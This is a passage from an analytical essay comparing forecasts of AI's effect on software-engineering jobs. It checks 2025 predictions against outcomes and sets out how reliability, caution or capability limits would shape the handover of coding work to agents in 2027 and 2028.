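| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% | Nearly 12% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the range Amodei gave. In it, AI does the vast majority of knowledge work with nearly no help and creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people. Anthropic's example of a new task is a nurse checking how well an AI sorts patients by urgency. The scenario therefore leaves people with hardly any new checking to do, either because AI has become reliable or because employers have stopped checking its work.

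In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly by itself, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it. A forecaster who thinks reliability is the limit would lower the setting for how much AI does by itself. One who thinks caution is the limit would lower adoption, but expect it to catch up quickly. One who thinks agents lack skills would lower capability, and the other two settings would then matter less.

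The model leaves out recessions and policy changes, and several economists who reviewed it questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. The model is more useful for seeing what a forecast assumes than for choosing between forecasts.

### How the predictions of 2025 turned out

Some predictions about software engineers are old enough to check. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could write code as a sort of mid-level engineer. By May, *The Coming White Collar Unemployment Wave* (Harrison, 2025) had reported this as a stronger prediction, that AI would soon replace mid-level engineers.

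The weaker claim was partly right. By about the end of 2025, the best public models could complete half of coding tasks nearly five hours long. But a mid-level engineer doesn't fail half of such tasks, and also decides what to build and reviews other people's work. The stronger claim was wrong on any reading, since Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of engineers at firms that had adopted agents by early 2026.

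In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that share for its own code in September 2026, a year after the deadline, though it may have passed 90% earlier. The company still employs engineers to direct and review the work. The prediction was more accurate about code than about jobs, and anyone who equated AI's share of coding with its share of job losses would have expected far more layoffs than have happened.

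One prediction in "AI 2027", for late 2026, has held up better. It described a junior job market in turmoil because AI could do everything that a computer science degree teaches, while people who could manage and quality-control teams of AIs did very well. The employment and enrolment figures fit this description. The stated reason is more doubtful, because the best agents still fail many of the SWE Atlas tasks and much of the fall in junior hiring came before coding agents.

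In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, forecast "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, a period that ends in August 2027. Newport quotes this forecast in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* and also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he was "delighted" to be wrong about a jobs apocalypse.

These predictions were more accurate about what AI would be able to do than about how soon employers would need fewer people. All three views can explain that difference, so the record alone isn't evidence for one view over the others.

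### What each view predicts for 2027 and 2028

If reliability is the limit, companies should hand work over gradually, starting where mistakes do the least harm. Under the assumptions used earlier for an agent that starts with a 2% fault rate, human review starts to cost more than it saves in spring 2027 for ordinary features and around the end of 2028 for payment code. Evidence for this view would be a rise in the share of agents' changes released without human approval, first for prototypes, then for ordinary features and last for payments, while the rates of incidents and reverts stay flat.

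If people are needlessly cautious, automation could increase suddenly. A company that already has a good enough agent only needs to change its approval rules, and a competitor that sees this work safely may follow within weeks. A large increase in unsupervised work without a new model or a rise in faults would support this view. Products such as Claude Ship and PyTorch's GreenLight, which approve some changes without a person, make such an increase easy to observe. The July-to-August survey in which more organisations came to expect human approval is weak evidence against an early jump.

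Cheap automated checking could produce a jump on the reliability view too. In the example at the start of this section, removing human review raises the gain from 35% to 127% without any improvement in coding. The result of Chen and Stratton's simulation also depends mostly on whether review speeds up. Telling the two kinds of jump apart would require knowing what changed before companies removed their reviewers. Checking was the obstacle if a company first brought in a better checker, while caution was the obstacle if it changed nothing else and had no problems as a result.

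If agents are limited by ability, companies should hand over more work as new models become more capable. A model that asks better questions would take over vaguely described work soon after its release, even at companies that haven't loosened their checks. Reviewers should send work back mostly for missed requirements and poor design, and these problems should become rarer after particular model releases, in line with scores on tests such as HiL-Bench and SWE Atlas.

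The views differ most clearly on tasks where stakes and difficulty pull in opposite directions.

| Task at the online shop | If reliability is the limit | If caution is the limit | If ability is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vaguely described prototype for the marketing department | Early | Soon after the company changes its rules | Late |
| An exactly specified change to which staff can see customers' addresses | Late | Soon after the company changes its rules | Early |

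The code for the second task is easy to write, but a mistake could leak private data without failing any test. The ability view predicts that a company will give this task to an unsupervised agent while people still build the prototypes. The opposite order would support the reliability view.

A company could test the three views by recording four things about each agent-written change: which model wrote it, how much harm a fault would do, whether a person approved it, and why anyone sent it back or undid it. Most of this is already in the tools that teams use to manage code. The potential harm usually isn't, so someone would have to estimate it before the change is released, when nobody yet knows whether it works. These records would be much more useful than figures on junior hiring or the total amount of agent-written code. Junior hiring can't show which view is right, because an agent that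 needs checking can replace a junior who needs checking too. The total can't either, because it should grow under all three views.
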